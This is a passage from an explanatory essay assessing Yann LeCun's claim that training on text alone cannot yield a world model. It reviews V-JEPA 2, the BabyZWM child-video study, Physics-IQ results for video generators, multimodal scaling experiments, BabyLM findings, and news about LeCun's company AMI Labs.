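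The robot tests are a more extreme example. The researchers gave the same tasks to Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video, about 1,250 times what a four-year-old has seen. Cosmos reached the right position in 80 per cent of trials but never picked up a cup or box and put it somewhere else. In the same laboratory, V-JEPA 2-AC did this in 80 per cent of trials with the cup and 50 per cent with the box. Cosmos was at a disadvantage because it took four minutes to plan each movement, even though it considered only a tenth as many possibilities. This disadvantage comes from generating pictures, and training on twenty times as much video did not make up for it.

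LeCun can reasonably take the comparison with Cosmos as evidence for JEPA, but the comparison doesn't support an argument based on the quantity of video.

### The 2026 successors

The direct successor, V-JEPA 2.1, came out in 2026. According to *JEPA Guided Diffusion* (2026), it adds "dense predictive supervision" and "deep self supervision", two changes to the training signal that make the codes more precise about where things are and when events happen. *Human-JEPA* (2026) mentions two other new designs, LeJEPA and LeWorldModel, which prevent collapse more simply by controlling how the codes are distributed. In a collapsed model every clip has the same code, so the codes have no spread, and training can penalise that directly.

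Other research uses V-JEPA 2 to evaluate other models. *Improving the physics of video generation with VJEPA-2 reward signal* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used it to guide the video generator MAGI-1 and made the generated videos about 6 per cent more physically plausible. V-JEPA 2 must therefore have learned something about physics that the generator was not using. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026) develops the method further and reports substantial improvements without extra training. It also notes that V-JEPA 2 has a limited understanding of weight and friction.

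LeCun told an audience in Paris in July 2026 that his company's models can already detect when something impossible happens in a video. This is consistent with V-JEPA 2's success at recognising when a video looks wrong, which is easier than predicting what should have happened.

### Learning from a child's own view

Internet video differs from what a child sees, since people edit it and mostly film what they find interesting. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) used video much closer to a child's experience. They trained a network, BabyZWM, on 868 hours of first-person recordings from 34 children aged between about five months and five years. That is roughly three months of waking life, or a twentieth of LeCun's 16,000 hours. They trained another version on 132 hours from a single child.

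BabyZWM predicts pixels, the method LeCun gave up on. It receives all of the first frame in a pair but only a tenth of the second, in scattered patches, and has to fill in the rest. The two frames are 150 to 450 milliseconds apart. If one of the patches includes the tip of the falling pen, it shows which way the pen fell. The visible patches remove most of the uncertainty that causes blurring. In one check on internet videos, revealing a tenth of the second frame removed 90 per cent of the prediction error.

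The training also separates what things look like from how they move. The network can get an object's appearance from the first frame, so the patches from the second frame mainly provide information about motion.

Aw and colleagues use this to get answers from the network without training it on labelled examples. To find the outline of a cup, they move one patch of the cup slightly in the picture and have the network predict the rest. The parts that move with the patch belong to the cup. This resembles the experiments babies do with toys, except that the researchers choose what to move and no physical object moves.

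The results were good for so little video:

- **Motion:** BabyZWM tracked points in difficult real videos about as well as systems trained on labelled data, though it did slightly worse than they did on computer-generated ones.
- **Depth:** Given two views of a scene, much as a person gets from two eyes, it judged which of two points was further away with over 90 per cent accuracy. This was better than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, two multimodal models from 2024.
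- **Objects:** It outlined objects about as well as some systems that had learned from human labels, but not as well as SAM 2, which learned from far more of them.
- **Simple physics:** It scored close to 100 per cent in almost all of five categories of events involving a hand and one or two objects.

One of the physics categories tests what happens to an object when its support moves, as in LeCun's example of the pushed table. But the test is easy to pass. The network sees where the hand ends up, and its prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real second frame than the first frame was. A prediction that moves the object in the right direction but not far enough could still pass.

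The version trained on one child did about as well as the version trained on 34 in most tasks, even when it saw the recordings only once and roughly in the order in which the child had lived them. At LeCun's later rate of 2 megabytes a second, 132 hours comes to

$$132\times3{,}600\times2\times10^6\approx9.5\times10^{11}\ \text{bytes}$$

This is about a hundredth of the public text he counts. The study is therefore some of the best evidence for premise 4, that a system can learn about the physical world from video, and against premise 2, that the amount of data limits what it learns.

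Other comparisons in the study support the same conclusion. Aw and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on the children's recordings, and it scored well below BabyZWM on the physics test, although the standard V-JEPA 2 also scored close to 100 per cent in most categories. The gap may partly reflect how the researchers tested the models, since V-JEPA 2 has no built-in way to produce answers without extra training. But they also trained versions of their own network on the same recordings while hiding equal shares of both frames, and these versions did much worse.

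The study does not show that BabyZWM sees the world as a child does. It did not directly compare the network with children on the same tests. Aw and colleagues assumed that people would score close to the maximum and used systems trained on labelled data as a stand-in for them. They did not test object permanence, the understanding that a toy still exists when it is behind the sofa, because the network processes only two frames at a time. They also wrote the procedures for extracting answers from the network by hand, so BabyZWM did not get all of its abilities from the recordings. They suggest, plausibly, that evolution may have given children something similar.

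The child's actions also make the recordings more informative. A child turns towards whatever is interesting, picks it up and drops it, and the camera records the result, so the network learns from the child's experiments.

### Physics in generated video

Video generators are a more demanding test because they have to show in full what happens next. Yang, Walker and colleagues argued in *Position* (2024) that video holds important information about the physical world that is difficult to express in language, and that generators could use it for planning and simulation. A 2025 paper involving Google DeepMind researchers makes an even larger claim in its title, *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*.

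Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) introduced a test called Physics-IQ in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* to measure how well video generators predict physical events. They filmed 66 events, such as a row of dominoes falling with a rubber duck in the way. A generator receives the first three seconds of a film, or only the last frame of those three seconds, usually with a short description of the scene, and has to generate the next five seconds.

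Three of the four measures compare where, when and how much things move in the real and generated videos. The simplest marks the area $A$ where something moved in the real video and the area $B$ where something moved in the generated one, and calculates

$$\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If each area covers 100 pixels and they share 50, the result is $50/150$, or about 0.33. The fourth measure compares the pixels directly. Motamed and colleagues filmed every event twice, because even real dominoes don't fall exactly the same way each time. They scaled the scores so that the second film would get 100 per cent.

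The best of the eight models tested scored 29.5 per cent. How realistic a model's videos looked had no relation to its score. A model can generate a realistic-looking domino and still show it passing through a solid object.

Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) checked the test in *Physics-IQ Verified* and found that more than a third of the descriptions were unclear or wrong. They rewrote them, removed irrelevant movements from the reference films and changed the scoring, so their scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Six newer models received the following scores out of 100:

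| Model | Original descriptions | Improved descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.7 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 31.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 34.8 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 23.3 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 15.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 23.8 | 25.3 |

Even the best of these scores far below the second real film. But Sora 2's results show that physics isn't the only thing that affects the score. In October 2025, shortly after the model's release, a single run with the original descriptions scored 40.6, the highest figure in the study. In April 2026 the same test gave 15.7. Improved descriptions raised the April score by almost 11 points, largely by stopping the camera from moving when it should have stayed still, and camera movement is weak evidence of whether a model understands physics.

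The test can also give a low score to a plausible video that differs from the real one, as Rädsch and colleagues acknowledge. If a real pen falls to the left and a generator shows it falling convincingly to the right, the areas of movement hardly overlap. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a model has failed to learn how objects move. Similarly, the taxi network turned out to have a largely accurate street map behind the strange one.

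Other researchers use simulated worlds, where they can control everything and know the exact laws. Kang and colleagues (2024) used them to study whether larger generators are better at classical mechanics. *Apple-$\pi$* (2026) tests models on both simulated and real scenes and finds that they do worse on the real ones, even though the same laws apply. The models also have more trouble when several laws apply in turn. For instance, if a ball rolls off a shelf and hits another ball, its speed when it leaves the shelf affects the fall, and its speed at the end of the fall affects the collision. Generators often fail to carry such quantities over correctly from one stage to the next.

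Nearly all of these generators also take instructions in words, so if they did well, it would be hard to tell how much of their success came from video and how much from text. Their poor results are easier to interpret. Together they have been trained on enormous amounts of video, yet they can produce realistic pictures without getting the physics right.

### Robots that predict and robots that imitate

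Robot developers now choose between two main starting points. A vision-language-action model starts from a model trained on images and text, then learns to imitate recordings of people operating robots. A model based on video prediction first learns from video how scenes change, then uses its predictions to choose the robot's movements.

Assran and colleagues argue that imitation models need many high-quality, successful demonstrations, and that it is unclear whether they can learn behaviour that nobody has demonstrated. A model that learns by prediction can also learn from failures, since a film of a dropped cup shows what happens when the grip is too loose. V-JEPA 2-AC was trained on about 23,000 recordings of both successes and failures. It outperformed Octo, which supports this argument, but Octo dates from 2024 and the test covered only a few simple tasks.

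The case against starting from language is partly about what a model has to output. In his doctoral thesis, *Video as the Language of Embodied Intelligence*, Chen (2025) points out that multimodal language models often fail to estimate distances. He first gave such models better spatial reasoning, which helped, but he concluded that words are a poor way to express the movements a robot has to make and turned to generating video of the task instead. He calls his own video model for planning robot movements "preliminary yet promising".

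More recent designs often combine the two approaches. In *JEPA-WAM* (September 2026), a robot receives its task in words and as a generated picture. A frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder turns the picture into codes, and other networks use these codes, the words and the current camera view to predict the coming video and the robot's actions. *JEPA Guided Diffusion* combines the same encoder with language to forecast traffic scenes. Both systems use JEPA to produce codes and other networks to predict the future, including networks that generate the kind of detailed video LeCun wanted to avoid.

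JEPA-WAM uses these codes because a generated picture of a task may not look much like the robot's real surroundings. The paper also cites research suggesting that models that predict codes handle damaged or partly hidden images better than models that reconstruct pixels.

### What video has added

Models have learned from video, but not from text, to take a camera's view of a particular scene and predict how it will change over the next few seconds. A written account of a kitchen might mention that someone reached for a cup, but it rarely gives the cup's position to the centimetre or the moment the fingers closed. V-JEPA 2-AC can work with that kind of detail, and for short tasks it has a world model in LeCun's narrow sense.

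V-JEPA 2's ability to act came only partly from internet video, however. Such video shows what people did but not the commands that would make a robot do the same, so the researchers had to add recordings of a robot together with its movements. They used only 62 hours of these, compared with a million hours of video. The model also needed a language model to answer questions, and even the kitchen test required people to label examples of each action. V-JEPA 2-AC still can't plan a longer task without intermediate pictures, and it lacks most of the everyday skills LeCun uses to show what text can't teach.

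Some facts may be as hard to get from ordinary video as others are to get from ordinary text. Aw and colleagues left sensitivity to weight out of their physics test because a hand pushes a light object and a heavy one in much the same way. A video of the push alone doesn't show whether a box is full of books or empty. It would also have to show the box landing on a cushion, or a label that says what's inside.

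## What changes when images and video are added to text

One way to test whether text lacks information that a world model needs is to train two networks of the same design on the same text and give one of them pictures as well. If text does lack that information, the network with pictures should do better, even on questions asked entirely in words, such as what a marble does when someone pushes the table under it. This test is more direct than comparing models trained only on text with models trained only on video, which differ in so many ways that the comparison can't show what either kind of data lacks.

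Let $Q$ be the answer to such a question, $T$ the text and $V$ the visual data. The pictures then add

$$I(Q;V\mid T)=H(Q\mid T)-H(Q\mid T,V)$$

bits, the uncertainty that reading leaves and looking removes. This can't be negative, since an ideal learner could always ignore the pictures. A real network's score can still fall, because images take up some of its capacity and the captions that come with them change what it reads. The score can also stay the same when the pictures hold the answer and the network fails to extract it. A clear gain would therefore tell us more than the absence of one.

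### One network for words and pictures

Most earlier systems added vision to an already trained language model, which made it hard to tell what they had learned from images. In *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), Tong, Fan and colleagues from Meta and New York University, including LeCun, started with an untrained network instead. It predicts the next token of text and generates images by removing noise. Its training data include web text, captioned pictures, video and recordings from robots.

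The network gets some help from earlier training, because pictures reach it through SigLIP 2, an encoder that had already learned from images paired with words. When the researchers fed in raw pixels instead, the network generated worse images, but it answered questions about pictures nearly as well and predicted text slightly better.

In the main comparison, one network trained on 520 billion tokens of text, and others trained on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of visual data, with each picture counted as 256 tokens. Adding video left prediction of ordinary web text as good or slightly better, while adding captioned pictures made it slightly worse. Tong and colleagues attribute the decline to the captions, which are unlike other writing, rather than to the pictures.

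They describe vision and language data as complementary, but text helped vision more than visual data helped language. Adding text to a fixed amount of visual data consistently improved image generation, while adding visual data to a fixed amount of text changed text prediction very little. Video did help with questions about pictures. A network trained on 20 billion tokens of such questions and 80 billion tokens of video did better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone, as did a network trained with plain text in place of the video.

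The paper's introduction calls text "a lossy compression of reality" and claims that language models miss much of the world's physics and geometry. The experiments don't test this claim, because the only measure of the networks' ability with text is perplexity. If a network needs $L$ bits to encode the average token, its perplexity is

$$2^{L}$$

A perplexity of 13 means the network's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 13 equally likely tokens. At $10^{21}$ FLOPs, the joint network had a perplexity of 13.3 on web text and the text-only network 13.6, so the joint network was better by about 0.03 bits per token. With a different internal design, the joint network was worse by about the same amount, at 12.3 against 12.0.

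Differences this small may have nothing to do with knowledge of the world. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta and Oxford, paired the same text with several kinds of image. Plain coloured backgrounds lowered the text perplexity by 0.21 and random noise lowered it by 0.18, whereas video raised it by 0.05 and photographs by 0.08. A plain background can't teach a network how objects behave. The researchers think easy images help the network train, while complicated ones compete with text for its capacity.

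### Predicting a robot's view

Tong and colleagues also tested their networks on what they call world modeling. The network receives four frames from a moving robot's camera and a movement written as numbers, and has to generate the resulting view. Like V-JEPA 2-AC, it plans by comparing predicted results with a picture of the goal, here for 120 sequences of eight movements. This is a world model in LeCun's narrow sense, although each plan covers only two seconds.

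A network trained on half navigation data and half general video produced better plans than one trained on the same total amount of navigation data alone. Text also helped, though less than video. Text may have helped because the commands are themselves text, so a network that processes text well may simply follow them better.

In another experiment, the researchers varied the share of navigation data within a fixed budget of 200 billion tokens. One per cent was enough for competitive results, and increasing the share improved them by almost nothing. The researchers conclude that the ability comes mostly from general training. That is plausible, but the rest of the mixture included video clips labelled with descriptions of physical actions, so the network's practice at connecting actions with results was not limited to the navigation data.

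### Why vision needs more data

A developer with a fixed amount of computing can train a large network on a little data or a small one on a lot. Tong and colleagues tried many combinations and measured how the best network size $N$ and the best number of tokens $D$ grow with the computing budget $C$:

$$N\propto C^{a},\qquad D\propto C^{b},\qquad a+b=1$$

For language, $a$ was 0.47 and $b$ was 0.53, so with 100 times as much computation, the network should be about 9 times as large and train on about 11 times as much text. For vision, $a$ was 0.37 and $b$ was 0.63, so the network should be less than 6 times as large and train on about 18 times as much visual data.

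The amount of visual data a network needs per token of text grows as $N^{0.57}$, where $N$ is its number of parameters. A network with 100 billion parameters needs 14 times as much visual data per token of text as one with a billion, and a network with a trillion needs 51 times as much.

The difference was smaller in a mixture-of-experts network, which contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. The exponents were 0.41 and 0.59 for language and 0.36 and 0.64 for vision, which by the same calculation reduces the factor of 51 to about 10. When the split between text and images was not set in advance, the network used far more of its experts for text.

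These results fit Finzi and colleagues' estimate that a text token holds more learnable structure than an image token. They are also another reason not to compare text and images by counting bytes.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, found quite different exponents. For language, they were about 0.65 for network size and 0.35 for data. For multimodal data, the data exponent rose from 0.31 to 0.38 as the share of that data increased, so both kinds of data favoured larger networks. But these networks take images as input and predict only the accompanying text, never the images themselves. The claim that "vision is data-hungry" may therefore apply to learning to generate images but not to learning to use them.

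### What language gives and gets back

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* treated language, describing pictures and generating pictures as three separate abilities. In each experiment, the researchers kept the training data for one ability at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens for another.

Adding language improved all four groups of questions about pictures. It also improved image generation, even when the network had no description to follow, so language seems to have taught the network something more general than how to follow descriptions. Training on captioned pictures improved image generation but slightly lowered the language scores, a drop the researchers again attribute mainly to the style of captions. Training on image generation did little for language or for answering questions about pictures.

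The researchers then tried 21 mixtures of a trillion tokens each. The table shows four of them. GenEval tests whether a generated picture matches its description.

| Language / captioning / generation (%) | Text perplexity (lower is better) | Language tests (%) | Questions about pictures (%) | GenEval (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 45 / 45 | 19.3 | 41.9 | 32.7 | 0.15 |
| 50 / 25 / 25 | 16.0 | 46.6 | 37.0 | 0.22 |
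| 70 / 25 / 5 | 15.7 | 46.9 | 38.5 | 0.24 |
| 90 / 5 / 5 | 15.5 | 48.1 | 35.8 | 0.20 |

From the first row of the table to the last, the captioning data falls from 450 billion tokens to 50 billion, yet the network answers more questions about pictures correctly. Its score on the questions that depend most on vision, such as counting objects or judging depth, rises from 42.9 to 46.3 per cent. All the networks had some extra training on picture questions before the test. Scores for similar mixtures often differ by a point or more, so only the large differences in the table mean much.

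The advantage of language persisted in larger networks, which had 13.5 billion parameters and were trained on two trillion tokens. Moving from the second mixture to the third raised the language score from 52.9 to 54.3 per cent and the score for questions about pictures from 41.4 to 43.1. The GenEval score rose slightly, from 0.467 to 0.482, even though the third mixture included a fifth as much training on image generation.

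This is the opposite of what one would expect if text carried less information than vision. However, the researchers had mostly used still images, and a photograph of a cup on a table doesn't show what happens when somebody moves the table.

### Asking about the world in words

Wu and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the test described at the start of this section. They trained every network on 250 billion tokens of text and added 0, 25, 50 or 75 billion tokens of captioned pictures and illustrated documents. The networks had no pretrained vision encoder, so all their visual knowledge came from this training. The largest used 3 billion parameters for each token.

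The researchers report that pictures improved the networks' answers to text-only spatial questions about mazes and maps, with the largest improvements in the largest networks. This result, if correct, is what LeCun's argument predicts. The full results are less convincing because the scores fluctuate during training. The table gives the largest network's final score on these questions and its average over the last three checkpoints, which were 25 billion tokens apart. The last column is for PIQA, a test of physical common sense in which the network chooses which of two methods would achieve an everyday goal.

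| Multimodal tokens added (billions) | Spatial questions, final (%) | Spatial questions, average of last three (%) | PIQA, final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.0 | 38.1 | 78.4 |
| 25 | 39.3 | 39.2 | 77.8 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 36.3 | 78.7 |
| 75 | 41.4 | 42.2 | 77.8 |

The network with the most pictures did best on spatial questions by either measure, but the averages don't rise steadily with the number of pictures. The network trained on 50 billion multimodal tokens scored below the text-only one. The documents and captions also contained extra words, which may have helped with mazes and maps. A network trained on those words without the pictures would show how much the words contributed, but Wu and colleagues didn't include one.

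Adding pictures made no consistent difference on PIQA. PIQA is the more relevant test because LeCun's argument is about everyday physics, and the result gives no sign that the pictures supplied information the text lacked.

Wu and colleagues also estimate from their fitted curves that a network with the largest share of multimodal data needs about 10 per cent less computing on text to predict text equally well, but uses about 27 per cent of the original amount of computing on multimodal data. Pictures and their captions can replace some text for this purpose, but they take more computing than the text they replace.

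### Learning from a child's share of words

Visual input has not so far reliably improved performance on language tests, even for networks trained on very little text, where pictures might matter more. Training with images has sometimes lowered grammar scores. These results, summarised in *Loop Before You Leap* (Hotta, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026), come from the BabyLM Challenge, a research competition that limits networks to 100 million words. That is far closer to a child's experience than trillions of tokens. In 2024 and 2025 the competition had a track for networks that also received images.

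They found the same drop in their own experiment and looked for its cause. They trained one set of networks on 100 million words of ordinary text, and another on 50 million words of text and 50 million words of captions, with a picture for each caption. On BLiMP, a grammar test, the average score for a standard network fell from 75.2 per cent with text alone to 71.4 per cent with captions and pictures.

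Hotta and colleagues then trained a network on the captions without the pictures. Their design, which runs its layers four times, scored 76.2 per cent when trained only on ordinary text, 70.5 per cent with captions but no pictures, and 72.3 per cent with both captions and pictures. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the change in the training text and the way the researchers presented it. The pictures may even have helped, but with only three runs of each kind, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their effect extends from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 5.4.

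Grammar is a weak test of knowledge of the world. BLiMP checks whether a network prefers a correct sentence to a similar incorrect one, as in "the cups fall" and "the cups falls". Choosing correctly requires knowing that a plural noun takes a plural verb, but not which way cups fall, since "the cups fall upwards" is also grammatical. A network could learn a great deal of physics from pictures without improving its score, or lose points because the captions it trains on contain few of the constructions in the test.

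The same study also tested knowledge of the world with EWoK and knowledge of concepts with COMPS. For the standard network, training with pictures and captions raised the EWoK score by 0.04 points and lowered the COMPS score by 0.6. Hotta and colleagues caution that changes this small don't prove that pictures had no effect on these abilities.

### Two readings of a small gain

So far, adding visual data has done little to improve answers given in words. Perhaps text already held most of what the tests measure. The PIQA results fit this explanation, and so does the amount that language contributes to vision, which an earlier Meta study traced to text pretraining. But the tests are biased. People wrote the questions in words, about things they thought worth asking, so the questions are likely to cover the parts of everyday physics that people also write about elsewhere.

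The other reading is that the pictures held useful information and present methods failed to extract it. There is good evidence for this too. Tong and colleagues used only one video frame a second. A cup that falls from a table 75 centimetres high reaches the floor in

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.75}{9.8}}\approx0.39\ \text{seconds}$$

so most such falls would happen entirely between two frames. Hotta and colleagues gave their networks a single list of 768 numbers for each picture, which doesn't explicitly record where each object is. These are severe limits for a learner that is supposed to discover how things move.

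Training a network on text first can also make it underuse images, which *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* calls "vision laziness". The longer a network had trained on text before images were added, the weaker the activity in its visual layers and the less it attended to an image when describing it. Many multimodal models start from a trained language model, so they may learn less from images than they could.

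A further experiment in that study found that image generation had taught the network visual knowledge it couldn't yet use to answer questions. The researchers used computer-generated scenes of simple objects and removed one colour or shape from all the questions and captions, but left it in the image-generation training. With yellow removed, for example, the network could draw a yellow object but couldn't answer questions about one. When it was then given a little training on questions about yellow objects, it learned faster than a network that had never been trained on the colour. Across the colours and shapes tested, its average accuracy during this training was 13 to 27 percentage points higher.

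To separate the two readings, researchers could start with physical questions that a text-only network gets wrong, such as where a marble ends up after a particular push. They would train a second network on the same text plus video with enough frames to show the motion, and a third on the same text plus the same frames shuffled. They would then show each network the start of the event and ask it to predict the rest, and separately ask it about the event in words.

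If only the network with properly ordered video answered correctly in words, the text it had read lacked something that video supplied. If that network predicted the marble's path on screen but still gave the wrong answer in words, the fault would be in how it connects vision with language. If it failed at both, the method had not extracted the physics from the video, though a better method might. The first explanation would gain support if the text-only network caught up after reading more text, or if researchers had trouble finding questions it got wrong.

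## Why the argument persists

LeCun kept making the argument throughout 2026 with the same figures. The Next Web reports that at the RAISE Summit in Paris in July, he repeated the comparison he had made to Gamble in the spring, between what a four-year-old has seen and the text on the internet. On 30 November, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the figures again in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* ("Yann LeCun: Training AI on text alone can never achieve human-level intelligence", 2026), drawing on an interview clip shared on X.

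The clip may be months older than IT之家's article, which calls the interview recent but gives no date and doesn't name the interviewer. LeCun's words in the clip closely match what he told Gamble. In early December, CafeF's *Lấy ví dụ về một đứa trẻ 4 tuổi, “Bố già AI”* presented the clip to Vietnamese readers as a rebuttal of Elon Musk and Meta's head of AI, who had said days earlier that superintelligence was close. If LeCun recorded it in the spring, he wasn't responding to either of them.

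IT之家 also writes that the text is hardly worth mentioning next to what a child sees, although by LeCun's current figures the two amounts are about equal.

### Robots and self-driving cars

The argument still convinces people mainly because machines really do lag behind in the physical world. In November 2026 Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had completed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this conjecture about prime numbers since 1859. Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied on 22 November that there was still no level-5 self-driving car, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, and no robot that comes close to an eight-year-old (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*).

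He had made the same point in a speech in Seoul in October, saying that understanding language "turns out to be easy" but understanding the real world is not (The Korea Times, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, 2026).

Engineers grade self-driving cars from 0 to 5. A level-5 car could drive anywhere a person can, in any conditions, with nobody ready to take over. Robotaxis already carry paying passengers, but their operators limit them to certain areas. One user who replied to LeCun said that superhuman self-driving cars already exist and that the level-5 label is irrelevant. LeCun and this user could both be right, since a car can be safer than a human driver in one city and unable to drive in another.

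The examples work well as a reply to Musk. A proof in number theory is no evidence that a machine can load a dishwasher, and anyone who calls a system superintelligent should expect objections about everyday physical tasks.

They are much weaker as evidence about text. A self-driving car learns mostly from cameras and other sensors, so a lack of sensory data can't easily explain its failures. LeCun reminded Musk, who runs Tesla, that he has "billions of hours of training data". One billion hours is over 60,000 times what a four-year-old has seen, and about 11,000 times what a 17-year-old has. If all that driving hasn't produced a level-5 car, something other than the amount of data must be missing. LeCun would say the method is wrong, and he may be right, but that criticism doesn't depend on any claim about text.

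Journalists make the same substitution. Quartz illustrates LeCun's view that language models have no internal picture of reality with a generated video in which someone puts down a cup of coffee, and a minute later the cup has changed colour or vanished. But video generators are trained on footage that includes many cups, so this error isn't evidence that text carries too little information.

### What counts as human-level

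In the claim "We're never going to get to human-level AI by just training on text", both "human-level" and "just training on text" can be read very narrowly.

In spring 2025 LeCun told the Big Technology Podcast that LLMs "in their purest form" cannot invent new things. He said they are good at retrieving existing solutions but not at finding new solutions to new problems. He expected systems that would feel like having a PhD at your side but would really be an enormous memory. If Alpoge's proof is correct, a system built on a language model has since helped to solve a problem that had gone unsolved for more than 160 years, which looks very much like finding a new solution. In his reply to Musk, LeCun discussed cars and cats.

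He had already mentioned level-5 cars on the podcast, so the test wasn't new. He had also allowed that an inventive system might use an LLM as one component. But Claude is not a pure LLM. Infobae's *Más allá de ChatGPT* (2026) explains that current models combine next-token prediction with reinforcement learning, multi-stage reasoning and external tools.

The claim about pure LLMs may still be true, but it no longer describes the systems people are arguing about. Claims about "just training on text" have the same problem, because the leading developers also use images. The narrow sense of "world model" rules out a text-only system by definition. LeCun can always defend the narrow version, but it is of very little use for predicting what the next system will be able to do.

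### The supply of text

The argument also has a practical version, which doesn't depend on what text can teach in principle. "We've kind of run out of natural text data," LeCun said on the podcast. He put the amount already used at $10^{13}$ to $10^{14}$ tokens, which he described as the whole public internet. Companies were licensing private material, generating artificial text and paying people with doctorates to write more.

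By his account, then, the supply had run out by spring 2025. That date is only as reliable as his estimate of the total, which has grown two- or threefold since early 2024. Developers may well find or clean up more.

LeCun didn't call this a wall, but he did speak of diminishing returns. The scaling formula that Finzi and colleagues applied to text gives an idea of how small those returns might be. In that formula, a limited supply of data adds $(D_0/D)^{\beta}$ to a network's loss. With 30 trillion tokens, the addition is

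$$\left(\frac{1.49\times10^{9}}{3\times10^{13}}\right)^{0.285}\approx0.059\ \text{nats}\approx0.086\ \text{bits per token}$$

Doubling the text would lower the prediction error caused by limited data by 18 per cent, or about 0.015 bits per token. About 2.4 bits per token would remain unpredictable with any model or amount of text. More text of the same kind would therefore hardly improve a network's predictions.

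A tiny improvement in prediction can still matter, as in Sutskever's example of predicting the murderer's name in a detective novel. The formula also assumes that the new text resembles the old. A network might learn far more about cups from a trillion tokens of careful descriptions of falling, spilling and breaking than from a trillion more tokens of ordinary web pages.

If text runs short, developers will need something else, perhaps video or reinforcement learning, to keep improving their models. But a shortage wouldn't show that a world model can't be learned from the text they already have.

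LeCun himself is promoting a third, private data. He is chief science adviser to Tapestry, a project in which countries, companies and universities would jointly train an open model without handing over their data. Each would train a copy on its own computers and send only the resulting parameters to a central server, which would average them. He told the audience in Paris that the result could beat closed models because so much valuable data is private. He gave the example of India, where he doesn't expect any American or Chinese laboratory to fully serve all 22 official languages. Presumably at least some of this untapped data is text.

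### AMI Labs

The argument is also the founding idea of LeCun's company, AMI Labs. The company launched its website in January 2026 with the statement "Real intelligence does not start in language. It starts in the world." LeCun had told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta. He says that Zuckerberg supported his research, but that the first uses of world models would be industrial and so outside Meta's business.

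AMI announced its first funding round, of $1.03 billion, in March 2026. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* lists Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Bezos Expeditions as its co-leaders. Knees and Holtermann (2026) report in *The entire industry is digging the same trench* that the people involved called it a "coconut" round instead of a seed round. The company then had about a dozen employees, according to Fortune (2026). Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, came from Nabla, a French health-technology company that will get first access to AMI's models and hopes to build medical systems that American regulators will certify.

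By autumn AMI had not announced a product. Its co-founder Michael Rabbat told a conference panel in September that the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). He later said by email that it had no plans to announce products or a timetable, according to Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas*. This is not unusual for a company less than a year old, but it means outsiders can't yet check whether AMI's systems can do what LeCun says text-trained systems never will.

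LeCun has kept publishing research, including *Counterfactual World Models*, a preprint he released with Randall Balestriero and Kerda Varaku on 18 November 2026. It is about a question that ordinary world models can't answer. If an unknown current pushes a boat off course, where would the boat have ended up on a different heading in the same current?

According to Infobae, three researchers prove that a world model trained only on what actually happened lacks the information to answer questions about what would have happened otherwise, however large it is and however much data it has. For example, the record of a boat's voyage shows how the current affected the boat on the heading it took, but not how the same current would have affected it on another.

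Their remedy is to combine the observed result with the model's predictions for other actions. In the simplest case, where the current pushes the boat equally on any heading, the calculation is

$$\hat{s}(a')=f(s,a')+\big[s_{\text{obs}}-f(s,a)\big]$$

Here $f(s,a)$ is the predicted position for the heading $a$ that the boat took, $s_{\text{obs}}$ is where it ended up, and $a'$ is the other heading. If the boat finished two kilometres east of the prediction, the current must have pushed it that far east, so the prediction for $a'$ should shift by the same amount. In four physics simulators, the researchers' method raised the fit between predicted and true alternative outcomes ($R^2$) from 0.38–0.46 to 0.86–0.96 without retraining the models.

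The work has not been peer reviewed, and simulators are much tidier than real harbours. Still, it is an advance on a problem that matters for planning, because a system that can't separate a bad decision from bad luck will learn the wrong lessons. It is also in tension with the byte-count argument, because by LeCun's own proof a network could watch boats forever and still be unable to make that distinction. An assumption about how currents work helps, but more footage doesn't provide one.

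LeCun was making this argument years before his company, AMI, existed, while he worked for a company building its own language models. Critics sometimes dismiss the argument because he now has a company to promote, and Perfil's opinion column *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo* points out that he is a competitor as well as a "godfather" of AI. His opponents have more money at stake, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are spending tens of billions on the approach he calls a dead end.

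LeCun also has allies in the industry. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, whose work IT之家 compares with LeCun's, thinks AI needs to develop physical intuition by running simulations with a body in a virtual world before it derives formulas or writes code. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes Louis Castricato, who began to feel he had reached a dead end in his eighth year of studying LLMs.

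### Disputes about AI risk

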